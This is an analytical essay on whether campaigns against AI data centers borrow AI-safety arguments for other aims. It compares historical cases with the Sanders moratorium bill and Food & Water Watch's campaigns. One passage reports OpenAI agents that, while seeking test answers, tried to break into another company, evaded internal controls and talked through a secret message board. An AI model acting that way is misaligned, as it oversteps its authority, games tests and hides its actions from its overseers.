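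For plants built between 1976 and 1988, the same study attributed 72 percent of the cost increase to indirect costs, which include the pay of engineers and managers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes that most observers blame growing regulation for this extra labor. The libertarian Cato Institute describes rules that changed during construction and forced builders to redo their work, but it considers the effect of regulation hard to separate from that of bad management and design choices. Some rules followed accidents, such as the 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

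Shellenberger's own evidence suggests that reactor costs depend on more than safety rules. He compares the United States with France, where costs stayed fairly steady, and credits France's standard designs, single architect-engineer and several reactors on each site. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported that Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, rejects the Trump administration's view that regulation is the reason new reactors are expensive.

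Several causes combined at Diablo Canyon. PG&E first applied to build one reactor for $188.4 million. Two reactors at that price would have cost about $1.2 billion in mid-1980s dollars, but the plant cost $5.6 billion. Opponents' lawsuits and protests contributed to the increase. PG&E also had to strengthen the plant because of the earthquake fault it had missed, and its engineers used the wrong blueprints and installed safety equipment backwards. Nationally, demand for electricity was growing more slowly, although Shellenberger disputes that this explains the cancellations.

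The official experts lost the most trust. The cooling-system hearings discredited the assurances of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and Congress abolished the agency in 1974. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, thought the AEC was neglecting reactor safety and said so to the consumer activist Ralph Nader over dinner. Nader then toured the country teaching people how to stop or delay nuclear plants, and later said he did not want the waste problem solved because solving it would prolong the industry. Weinberg, who had wanted safer reactors, wrote that he was not proud of the conversation. His regret supports Ngo's worry about environmentalists who opposed nuclear power, but the hearings also confirmed his original complaint about safety.

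### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Biologists gave the first public warning about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, proposed precautions the next year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines that required stricter laboratory containment for more dangerous experiments, with P4 the strictest level and P3 the next.

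Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarreled with the university for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. The Harvard Crimson describes him as jumping at the chance to antagonize Harvard. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist who attended the hearings, said Vellucci hoped to make a national reputation. Gilbert had a stake himself, since he worked on recombinant DNA and later helped found the biotechnology company Biogen.

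The city council held its first hearing on June 23, 1976. High-school students opened it by singing "This Land Is Your Land". In the recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He was putting on a show at Harvard's expense, but the request was fair, since officials had to make a decision about public health.

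Some scientists also opposed the laboratory, including Harvard's own George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, so resentment of Harvard was not the only motive. On July 7 the council voted 5-4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, by the radical scientists' group Science for the People. The council also created a review board of residents, which spent months studying the subject. A three-month extension brought the halt to six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

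The board recommended letting the research proceed with extra precautions. The ordinance that followed (Cambridge City Council, 1977) made the NIH guidelines binding in the city and added the board's conditions. Vellucci fought for a ban and lost, then voted for the ordinance, and The Harvard Crimson noted that his vote made the decision unanimous. The ordinance was a poor result for him if he mainly wanted to obstruct Harvard, but he may have voted for it simply because he knew it would pass anyway.

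The biologists kept their standing. The feared disasters did not occur, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated. Companies wanted to know the rules before they invested, and Cambridge could tell them. Cambridge Day credits the debate for the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square, although the two research universities next door would have attracted companies in any case. Vellucci's grudge helped start the process but could not determine its outcome. The halt applied only to the riskier experiments and had an end date, and the council asked a group of residents to find out whether the work could go ahead.

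### Grey goo and nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which imagined machines that would build almost anything by placing molecules precisely. He also warned that if such machines could copy themselves and escaped control, they might consume the living world, a catastrophe that became known as "grey goo". As in the debate about AI, the fear came from one of the technology's leading advocates.

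In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organization that had campaigned against genetically engineered crops and corporate control of farming, published *The Big Down*, an 80-page report on nanotechnology. The group wrote that it wanted to turn the attention of citizens and governments from genes to atoms. The report called for a moratorium and devoted a section to "Gray Goo and Green Goo". According to Reason's *The Smaller the Better*, the report demanded that molecular manufacturing not proceed even in the laboratory.

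Taipei Times (2003) reported in February that the group's director, Pat Mooney, was not particularly worried about grey goo, the scenario that made headlines, in which tiny robots multiply until they crowd out human life. By the following year his group was calling grey goo a red herring. Discounting the danger in front of another audience is one of the four signs of a borrowed argument. However, Mooney did hold other safety concerns, including the unknown effects of very small particles on health. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering took up that concern in a 2004 report, while dismissing grey goo.

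The ETC Group did not get its moratorium. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which took molecular manufacturing seriously, replied in Nanotechnology Now that a worldwide ban would drive research underground and might create a dangerous black market. Late in 2003 Congress authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law replaced it with a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, as in a crystal, without the machines Drexler had proposed. The money went mostly to new materials, electronics and medicine.

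Drexler's program ended up outside the field he had made famous. In a published exchange that December, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Mihail Roco, who headed the government's nanotechnology program, dismissed the ETC Group as nonscientific. People who wanted public money for new materials had good reason to avoid association with both Drexler and the protesters.

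In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered debate and drawn attention away from serious issues, including competition between countries. He and Chris Phoenix had just argued that factories that could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. In a later letter, Drexler called the popular scenarios fantasies that had grown out of his early book, whose statements on the subject were obsolete within a few years. The correction did little to improve his standing with the funders.

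The ETC Group was only partly to blame. Smalley had argued in 2001 that no mechanical arm could pick up and place atoms as Drexler's designs required, and many chemists agreed. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had frightened a large audience with grey goo in *Wired* in 2000. Drexler might have lost the argument over funding even if Mooney had never mentioned him. Still, this is the clearest of the six cases in which other people's use of a warning made life harder for the person who had given it.

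### Environmental review and California housing

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 requires state and local agencies to study a project's environmental effects, and to reduce serious ones where feasible, before they approve it. Residents and organizations can sue if they think the study was inadequate. If a court agrees, it can order the agency to redo the study, which may take years. A neighbor who dislikes a block of apartments because of its tenants, its height or the lost parking therefore has a reason to object on environmental grounds, such as air quality. Construction unions have also used the law as leverage, dropping their objections when a developer agreed to hire union labor.

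Neighbors in Berkeley challenged the University of California's plan to build student housing at People's Park, arguing in part that the university should have studied the noise students would make. An appeals court agreed in 2023. The legislature responded with a law under which noise from residents does not count as an environmental effect, and the state's supreme court ruled for the university in 2024.

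The best-known counts of these lawsuits come from Holland & Knight, a law firm with a large land-use practice. The first study, *In the Name of the Environment* by Hernandez, Friedman and DeHerrera, examined all CEQA suits filed between 2010 and 2012 and found that about half challenged taxpayer-funded projects. Hernandez explained in a later article that they obtained the petitions through a public records request to the state attorney general, who by law receives a copy of each one. This gave them a nearly complete list and a method that others can repeat.

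Holland & Knight's later report, *CEQA Lawsuits Remain a Roadblock to Housing in California* (2023), found that lawsuits in 2020 alone challenged about 48,000 approved homes, just under half of the state's housing production. Hernandez (2023) found that suits between 2019 and 2021 challenged local plans that allowed more than one million new homes.

These figures count homes challenged in lawsuits, and they do not establish how many homes the suits prevented. A developer may win or settle and then build. A plan that allows a million homes may also produce far fewer, since landowners may never use the permission. One suit against a large plan can account for most of a year's total.

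Defenders of CEQA prefer to compare the number of lawsuits with the number of projects the law covers. A 2016 study by the consultants BAE Urban Economics for the Rose Foundation, an environmental foundation, found an average of about 195 suits a year statewide and estimated that fewer than one project in a hundred ended up in court. This measure can understate the effect of lawsuits. It counts a garage and a thousand apartments as one project each, and it misses cases where developers build less, or nothing, because they expect a suit. Each side used the number that helped it, but neither number measures how many of the people suing cared about the environment.

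In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that narrowed CEQA. Assembly Bill 130 exempted most housing on sites of up to 20 acres within existing towns and cities, if it met local planning rules and other conditions. Senate Bill 131 exempted several other kinds of project, including day-care centers, rural health clinics and some advanced factories. Environmental groups objected strongly to the exemption for factories, which can handle toxic materials.

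The environmental review law that ecologists relied on lost some of its reach once enough legislators saw it as a tool for blocking homes. As a result, people with an honest concern about pollution from a factory also lost a way to raise it. Ecologists themselves do not seem to have lost public trust because of the housing lawsuits.

### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive strontium-90 across the world. The body treats it like calcium, so it passed from grass through cows' milk into children's growing bones and teeth. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting baby teeth as a record of exposure, since they form at a known age and children lose them anyway.

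A committee of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth in December 1958, and dental schools helped prepare the samples. The committee gave each donor a button that said "I gave my tooth to science" and received about 320,000 teeth. The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published early results in the journal *Science* in 1961. They showed that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen along with nuclear testing. According to later analysis, teeth from children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as teeth from those born in 1950.

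Many people who cited such figures had aims beyond clean milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, saw a halt to testing as a step toward disarmament. Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, goes further in *Humanity has been Twice Blest*, arguing that opponents of the bomb chose the health hazards of radiation as their tool for stopping tests. He names the Rockefeller Foundation as their leader and suggests that its managers acted out of guilt over having financed the physicists who built the bomb.

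Even if Devanney is right about the motive, the teeth did contain strontium. The St. Louis committee had also protected itself against this criticism by adopting a policy of supplying information without taking a position on a test ban, although some members, including the biologist Barry Commoner, had campaigned against tests in their own names. A supporter of testing could check the committee's measurements without accepting its members' politics.

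The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. When President Kennedy urged Americans to support it, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukemia in their blood. The survey was one of several influences on the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous October, and the limited ban avoided a long dispute over inspections.

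The 1963 test ban treaty did what the health argument called for, but much less than the disarmers had hoped. Strontium-90 in children's teeth fell, while the United States went on to carry out most of its nuclear tests underground. The treaty addressed the stated danger closely enough that its supporters' other aims hardly mattered. The reputations of Louise Reiss and her colleagues improved.

Their success also helped opponents of civilian reactors. Wellock writes that activists at Bodega compared a reactor's possible releases with weapons fallout, and launched balloons to show where radioactive material might drift. The sound argument about fallout made people more willing to believe arguments about reactors, whether or not the doses were comparable.

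### Human operators in driverless vehicles

In 2023, the Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, backed California's Assembly Bill 316. The bill would have required a trained human operator aboard any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Supporters said a loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, takes a long distance to stop, and could kill many people if its software failed. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities.

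Requiring a driver addresses the danger, since a driver can take over from a failing machine, and it also preserves one job per truck. The bill required a state report on safety and on employment in transport before regulators could allow trucks without an operator, so lawmakers would have considered jobs as well as the safety record. The unions campaigned openly for both, so the bill looks more like the product of mixed motives than of a concealed one.

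Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, writing that existing law gave regulators enough authority over safety. He told the state's labor agency to work on the effect on jobs separately. The unions did not accept this separation and returned with a similar bill in 2024, which he also vetoed. Persistence after a concession is often the best sign that a group is using an argument for another aim, but it proves little here because Newsom had made promises on both safety and jobs and settled neither.

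A crash soon gave the unions' case some support. On October 2, 2023, ten days after the first veto, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. A person in the driver's seat would probably have kept the car stopped. Regulators suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

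The same argument came up in Boston in 2025, after Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began mapping the city's streets. City councilors proposed an ordinance requiring a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles and a study of the vehicles' effects, including on work. The Teamsters supported it, and ride-hailing drivers told councilors they feared for their income. Some blind residents spoke in favor of Waymo, which would let them travel without depending on a driver. The operator rule would have allowed driverless taxis on the streets but removed most of their commercial advantage, because each would still have needed a person to oversee it from inside.

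Waymo's safety record is the main evidence against such rules. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The comparison requires judgments about which roads to include and how many minor human crashes go unreported, and Waymo benefits from a favorable result. However, it cannot easily hide serious crashes, because American rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

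An error large enough to erase an 82 percent difference seems unlikely. The figures are less informative about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers covering 270 million miles would on average be involved in about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Data from cars driven mostly on city streets also can't show that a driverless truck is safe on a highway.

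Waymo's freeway service then failed in a way that a crash rate does not measure. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. According to Fortune, the company said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, November 2026).

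A human operator would almost certainly have recognized a row of police cars, so the unions' argument is sound on this point, whatever they want for their members. But it may not justify requiring an operator in every vehicle, because a rule that made the service too expensive would put passengers back in cars whose drivers crash more often. In November, California took a narrower step and stopped the cars only on the roads where they had failed.

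Cruise lost the most credibility, because regulators believed it had hidden what its car did. Independent road-safety experts have not visibly lost credibility from the unions' use of their arguments. Evidence on road safety arrives frequently, and claims about crashes can be checked against data from several hundred million miles of driving.

### How far the analogies reach

People keep citing these six cases because something memorable happened in them. Writers rarely record cases where borrowing a safety argument had little effect, so famous cases cannot establish how often borrowing does harm. Six cases would also be too few to estimate the rate well even if they had been chosen at random. Suppose the experts who gave the warning were harmed in two of the six, nanotechnology and, less clearly, nuclear power. In a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere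 between about 4 and 78 percent.

The histories also come largely from people with a stake in them. Shellenberger promotes reactors, Holland & Knight's clients include developers, and Gilbert was one of the scientists Vellucci was questioning. No one can know how many reactors utilities would have built in the 1970s without the Sierra Club.

Vellucci disliked Harvard, but Cambridge still became a center of biotechnology. Even this single case shows that a hostile politician's support for safety rules does not always ruin a field.

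The cases also suggest that limits on what officials will consider can lead people to borrow arguments, whatever their character. At Bodega no agency would consider the scenery, and under CEQA a neighbor could not sue over the kind of people who might move in, so opponents in both places had to argue on other grounds. Residents fighting a data center may face similar limits. If they do, changing what a planning board may consider would change how often they mention AI safety.

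These cases don't apply directly to catastrophic AI risk, because the dangers differ in how people can learn about them. Laboratories could measure strontium in teeth, and regulators can count crashes per mile. Biologists could start with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms and relax the rules when nothing went wrong. Loss of control over AI has no such record, and a long period without a disaster would be poor evidence about systems more capable than today's. The risk of grey goo was equally hard to measure, but nobody had built the machines it required, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

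Mistakes about AI would also have different consequences. A country that built too few reactors in the 1980s could build more later, although coal smoke killed people in the meantime. If borrowed arguments discredited a true warning about losing control of AI, it might be impossible to correct the error later. Unnecessary restrictions on AI could also lead to deaths, for example by delaying medical treatments. None of the six cases can show which of these mistakes is more likely.

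## The movement against data centers in its bills and campaign documents

Since October 2025, opponents of data centers have put many of their demands in writing, in letters to Congress, petitions, reports and a pair of matching bills. Readers can check for borrowed arguments more closely here than in the older disputes, because most of these documents are dated and the dangers they describe can be compared with the remedies they request.

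The movement's most important document is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced as S. 4214 on March 25. It would impose a national moratorium on building and upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill with him and introduced a House version in June. The Associated Press judged that neither chamber was likely to advance it, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), published by PBS. Sponsors of a bill that is unlikely to pass can ask for everything they want, so its text is good evidence of their aims.

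### The dangers in the findings

American bills often open with "findings" that give the sponsors' reasons. The findings in Sanders's bill begin with ten items listed as warnings about "catastrophic consequences" from AI, and six of them are about jobs. Sanders cites a reported plan by Jeff Bezos of Amazon to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots, and Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things". The head of Microsoft AI expects machines to take over most white-collar work within 18 months, and the head of Ford expects them to eliminate half of it within a decade. Sanders also cites forecasts of large job losses from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but pairs each with a broader warning from the same person. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon", and Amodei doubted that society is mature enough for the power it is about to receive.

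The other four items have little in common. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI to be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and ten times faster, which is a forecast of scale, not of any particular harm. Larry Ellison of Oracle foresees constant surveillance that will keep citizens "on their best behavior". Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. The last item describes a data center rather than giving a warning. Mark Zuckerberg is building it in Louisiana, and it is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

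Sanders also gives the personal fortunes of five of these men, from Gates's $101 billion to Musk's $826.6 billion. Their wealth supports the argument that a handful of very rich people should not decide what happens to everyone else's work, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

Six more findings list calls to slow down or regulate AI. None of them mentions water, electricity or noise, and none calls for a halt to building data centers. Hassabis and Amodei said they would support slowing down if other countries did too, but Sanders's own halt does not have that condition. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 1,000 people signed in 2023, asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies would not stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Sanders quotes it to support a moratorium on data center construction.

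Most of these witnesses run technology companies. This can make their warnings more credible, because an executive who says his product might be disastrous seems to be speaking against his own interest. But a forecast that AI will soon do most office work also promotes the product, and six of Sanders's ten warnings include a claim of this kind.

### Conditions for ending the halt

The bill covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site, whatever its computers are for, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Twenty megawatts, drawn all year, is roughly what 16,000 American homes use. A weather service might therefore have to wait for a supercomputer of that size, even though nobody expects forecasting software to escape human control.

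Congress would have to meet eight requirements before construction could resume, and only one deals with how AI behaves. It would require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten the well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".

Two requirements concern the economy. Congress must adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and it must ensure that AI companies share their wealth with the American people. The remaining five apply to any data center that a company builds or upgrades after the halt:

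- It must not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills.
- It must not worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities it affects must have the power to approve or reject it.
- It must receive no government subsidy.
- It must create union jobs, with prevailing wages and apprenticeships.

The halt would end only when every requirement was met. Even if Congress set up an agency to approve models and every model it approved were perfectly safe, construction would have to wait as long as one county could offer a data center a tax break. It would also have to wait if builders satisfied every neighbor and union but Congress had not yet created the agency. A later Congress could still pass a law lifting the halt before the requirements were met, so the list is mainly useful as a record of what the sponsors want in return for letting construction resume.

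In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports with eleven kinds of information about each data center. Six concern its surroundings: water use, energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater and heat, cooling chemicals, and noise. Two cover workers' pay and the number of jobs, and three cover financing, agreements with utilities and governments, and proof that the site has received no subsidies. The reports would not cover which AI models run there, how much computing power is used to train them, or whether any has misbehaved. This is partly because an energy secretary would naturally collect figures on energy. Those figures would give a rough idea of a site's computing power, but a government worried about losing control of AI would want to know far more.

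Counting the items in each part of the bill shows where the language of catastrophe is concentrated:

| Part of the bill | Items | Items that mention human survival, loss of control, superintelligence or a comparable danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the findings | 10 | 2 |
| Calls to slow or regulate AI | 6 | 4 |
| Requirements for ending the halt | 8 | 1 |
| Contents of the quarterly reports | 11 | 0 |

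Some of these classifications are debatable, and Amodei's remark about power could raise the first count to three. Even so, such dangers appear in six of the 16 reasons for acting but only one of the bill's 19 requirements.

The approval requirement also raises a worry about speech, because an agency that could block a model for threatening the "well-being of working families" might block it for what it writes about politics. The bill leaves the limits of that power to a later law. Critics who suspect that AI safety is a cover for controlling speech would find some support in this wording, but the bill does not specify what a chatbot may or may not write.

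### The case for reading it as a safety measure

Counting items gives every item equal weight, but the approval requirement could matter more for catastrophic risk than the other seven combined. A law that kept dangerous models off the market would be a major safety measure even if it also contained rules about apprenticeships. The halt could also reduce the danger, because companies have generally needed more computing power to train stronger models, and limiting the supply of data centers would probably slow them down.

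Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), described the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" and give democracy a chance to catch up. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented the halt to data center construction as a way to slow the technology as well as to protect people who live nearby.

The ban on upgrades also fits this aim. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center, so companies could not easily get around the halt by filling old buildings with newer chips. Yandle treated an exemption for existing firms as a sign of a bootlegger, and the bill would not give the largest AI companies one. They could keep running their current computers, an advantage over a newcomer with none, but they could not replace them with better ones.

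The ban on chip exports is the hardest part of the bill to explain as a concern about local nuisances, because keeping chips out of a foreign country would not protect a well in Michigan. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block sales of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. This makes sense to someone who fears that a halt in the United States would just move the work elsewhere. Sanders's office said the ban would stop a race to be "the first to build an AI that destroys the planet", although the same sentence mentions a race to eliminate jobs.

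However, the export ban uses the same mixed list of requirements as the halt, and the United States itself would not meet them on the day the bill took effect. A country with the world's strictest controls on superhuman AI could lose access to American chips because it subsidizes data centers or lacks comparable rules on union labor.

There are two larger gaps. Existing data centers would keep running, so a company could move computers from serving customers to training its next model. The approval requirement applies to products before their release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. Leicht had warned about safety victories like this, which may push the most capable systems out of public view.

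### How the wording changed

The U.S. Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for senators, had a version of the bill ready at 6:11 p.m. on March 24, hours before Sanders introduced it. The introduced bill contains no substantive change from that version, so Hinton's odds were not added overnight and no safety clause was removed.

The summary that accompanied the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the export ban as a way to promote "global AI safety coordination". In its version of the test, other countries must protect humanity from "AI safety concerns and existential risks" and also protect workers and the environment. Neither "AI safety" nor "existential" appears in the bill, whose export section refers back to the list of requirements. One of those requirements covers the future of humanity, so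 the summary is a defensible paraphrase, but it puts the catastrophic danger first, while the bill gives it no priority.

Summaries matter because busy people read them instead of the bills. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted two sentences from the bill's summary as "legislative text". One promises legislation to ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people", a phrase the bill does not contain.

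Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives' record lists it as H.R. 9442. The text her office posted contains the same provisions as the Senate bill, including the phrase about the future of humanity, but her announcement leaves that phrase out. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the approval requirement in almost the same words as the March release, but replaces the danger to "the future of humanity" with a danger to "long-term economic and social stability". The change suggests that she did not consider extinction her best selling point.

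Her nine cosponsors had their own priorities. In *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), Representative André Carson of Indiana spoke of families already facing high grocery, gas and housing costs, and of jobs that data centers might create or eliminate. Sanders mentions human survival more regularly in his speeches, though often at the end. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* quotes him listing the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and the environment before "even our very survival".

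These priorities are easy to confuse when people use the word "existential" for more than one of them. In the summary, it refers to risks to humanity. Ocasio-Cortez uses it for the harm AI does to "our society", such as government surveillance of Americans, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills. An environmental group had already used it for data centers' strain on local water and power. This resembles what Critch called a conflationary alliance, in which a shared word hides different meanings, but the bill's sponsors state their various aims clearly enough that a careful reader would not be misled.

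### Food & Water Watch before and after the summer of 2026

The environmental group Food & Water Watch campaigns against fossil fuels and for clean water. In October 2025 it demanded a full halt to new data centers, and said it was probably the first national organization to do so. *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025), its announcement, dealt almost entirely with water and energy. The group estimated that by 2028 data centers supporting AI could use 720 billion gallons of cooling water a year and enough electricity for more than 28 million households. The announcement referred to "so-called 'artificial intelligence'" and did not warn about superhuman machines.

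In December the group sent Congress a letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), signed by more than 230 organizations. The letter lists five harms: electricity use, water use, climate change, electricity prices and job losses. It bases the claim about job losses on an unnamed AI executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. Many of the signers had already campaigned against other infrastructure. These groups included Frack Action, Beyond Extreme Energy, Nuclear Watch South and a New York group called Stop the Algonquin Pipeline Expansion. None of the national signers was founded to work on AI safety.

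In a longer report on March 4, 2026, Food & Water Watch (2026) named lost jobs, social instability and corporate consolidation as effects of AI on society, much as the December letter had. The announcement, *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), listed power and water first and threats to children and democracy last. Three weeks later Mitch Jones, who manages the group's policy and litigation work, praised the Sanders bill in a statement quoted in the Common Dreams article *With First-of-Its-Kind Bill, Sanders and AOC Propose Moratorium*. Jones complained about electricity rates, water, farmland and the climate, but did not mention Hinton's estimate of the odds of extinction, which was in the bill.

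The number of signers passed 520 in June, but the passage quoted in *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) repeats word for word what the December letter said about lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration.

The change came between the June 11 letter and a campaign page that Food & Water Watch put up in September. The page, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, opens by citing top scientists who see a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It asks supporters to write to Congress in favor of a new bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. A later petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, makes the same appeal. On November 13, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) warned that companies such as Anthropic threatened the economy, democracy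 and the planet. Jones was the official who had spoken only of resources and communities in March.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new bill from Sanders and Casar, is very different from the one about data centers. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, including unreleased ones. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's summary doesn't mention water, electricity bills, subsidies or union labor.

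The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Some models already on sale might qualify, which would suit someone who wanted to stop AI altogether. But people in the industry with no obvious interest in water or zoning also supported the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), they included a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome if AI development continued on its present course.

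The change in vocabulary may be partly a response to events. The Common Dreams article *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* linked the bill to several incidents in which companies had lost control of their AI agents. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to break into another AI company while looking for answers to a test. They evaded internal controls and communicated through a secret message board, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only after the attack was over. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. An environmental campaigner who had been concerned mainly with data centers' water use could reasonably have begun to worry about AI safety that summer.

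He could also have followed an ally. Food & Water Watch had supported Sanders's data-center bill, and the group's extinction language appeared along with his next bill. Or its staff may have decided that fear of AI would now draw more support than fear for the water supply. The dates fit all three explanations. The group's delay until September counts somewhat against the last one, because a group looking for the most frightening argument could have used Hinton's warnings and the 2023 letter at any time in the preceding ten months or more of the campaign.

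The older demand has continued alongside the new one. In *Food & Water Watch's Promise to You*, DiFelice (2026) wrote on November 30 that the group still wants a moratorium on AI data centers and has pledged not to use generative AI in its own content. The pledge is closer to technopessimism or a boycott than to a safety measure, because refusing to use AI for writing does nothing to prevent loss of control. Still, a person who feared AI for any reason might join such a boycott.

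### The dispute over the NIMBY label

A national halt would apply to data centers everywhere, so the campaign's main demand does not fit the NIMBY label, though some of the 520 organizations probably have members who support the halt only to stop a data center near their own homes.

Organizers answer the charge partly by describing how the movement grew. Jim Walsh, the policy director of Food & Water Watch, told Truthout in *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow* that the movement was less about ideology than about communities recognizing that a few technology companies were exploiting shared resources and leaving the public with the costs. Saul Levin, an organizer in Washington, was open about the coalition being mixed. He hears a different reason for fighting a data center every day, according to People's Tribune's *Harms and Dangers* (2026).

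The group's stated strategy is to build from local fights toward a national halt. In June it and its allies launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. According to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers*, the coalition would support local organizing, share information and add pressure for national action. Connecting local fights in this way is what Snow and his colleagues called frame bridging. It gives someone bothered by noise from a data center a reason to care about a family in another state whose well is running dry.

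The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a better argument against the NIMBY label in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. A data center in one town can raise electricity bills for every customer in the utility's region. Developers who meet resistance may also move to a nearby district with weaker rules. After opponents in Memphis pushed back against one project, it moved across the state line, where it would affect the same air and water. Someone who cares only about air quality therefore has a good reason to want a federal rule and is not a NIMBY for wanting it.

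But AI Now's argument concerns pollution and prices, and it supports a halt only until rules can deal with them. Parts of the Sanders bill also serve local aims, although the bill is national in scope. Its community consent requirement would let residents veto data centers after the halt ended, which is what a NIMBY opponent wants most. The requirement would do little about catastrophic risk, because a company would need only one willing community to have a site for training a dangerous model.

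### The four signs applied to the bill

Only parts of the remedy address the catastrophic danger. Federal approval and the export ban do so directly, and the halt would probably slow AI down. Union wages, noise reports and a ban on subsidies have nothing to do with that danger. The September bill, which drops all of these, shows what Sanders proposes when catastrophe is the main subject.

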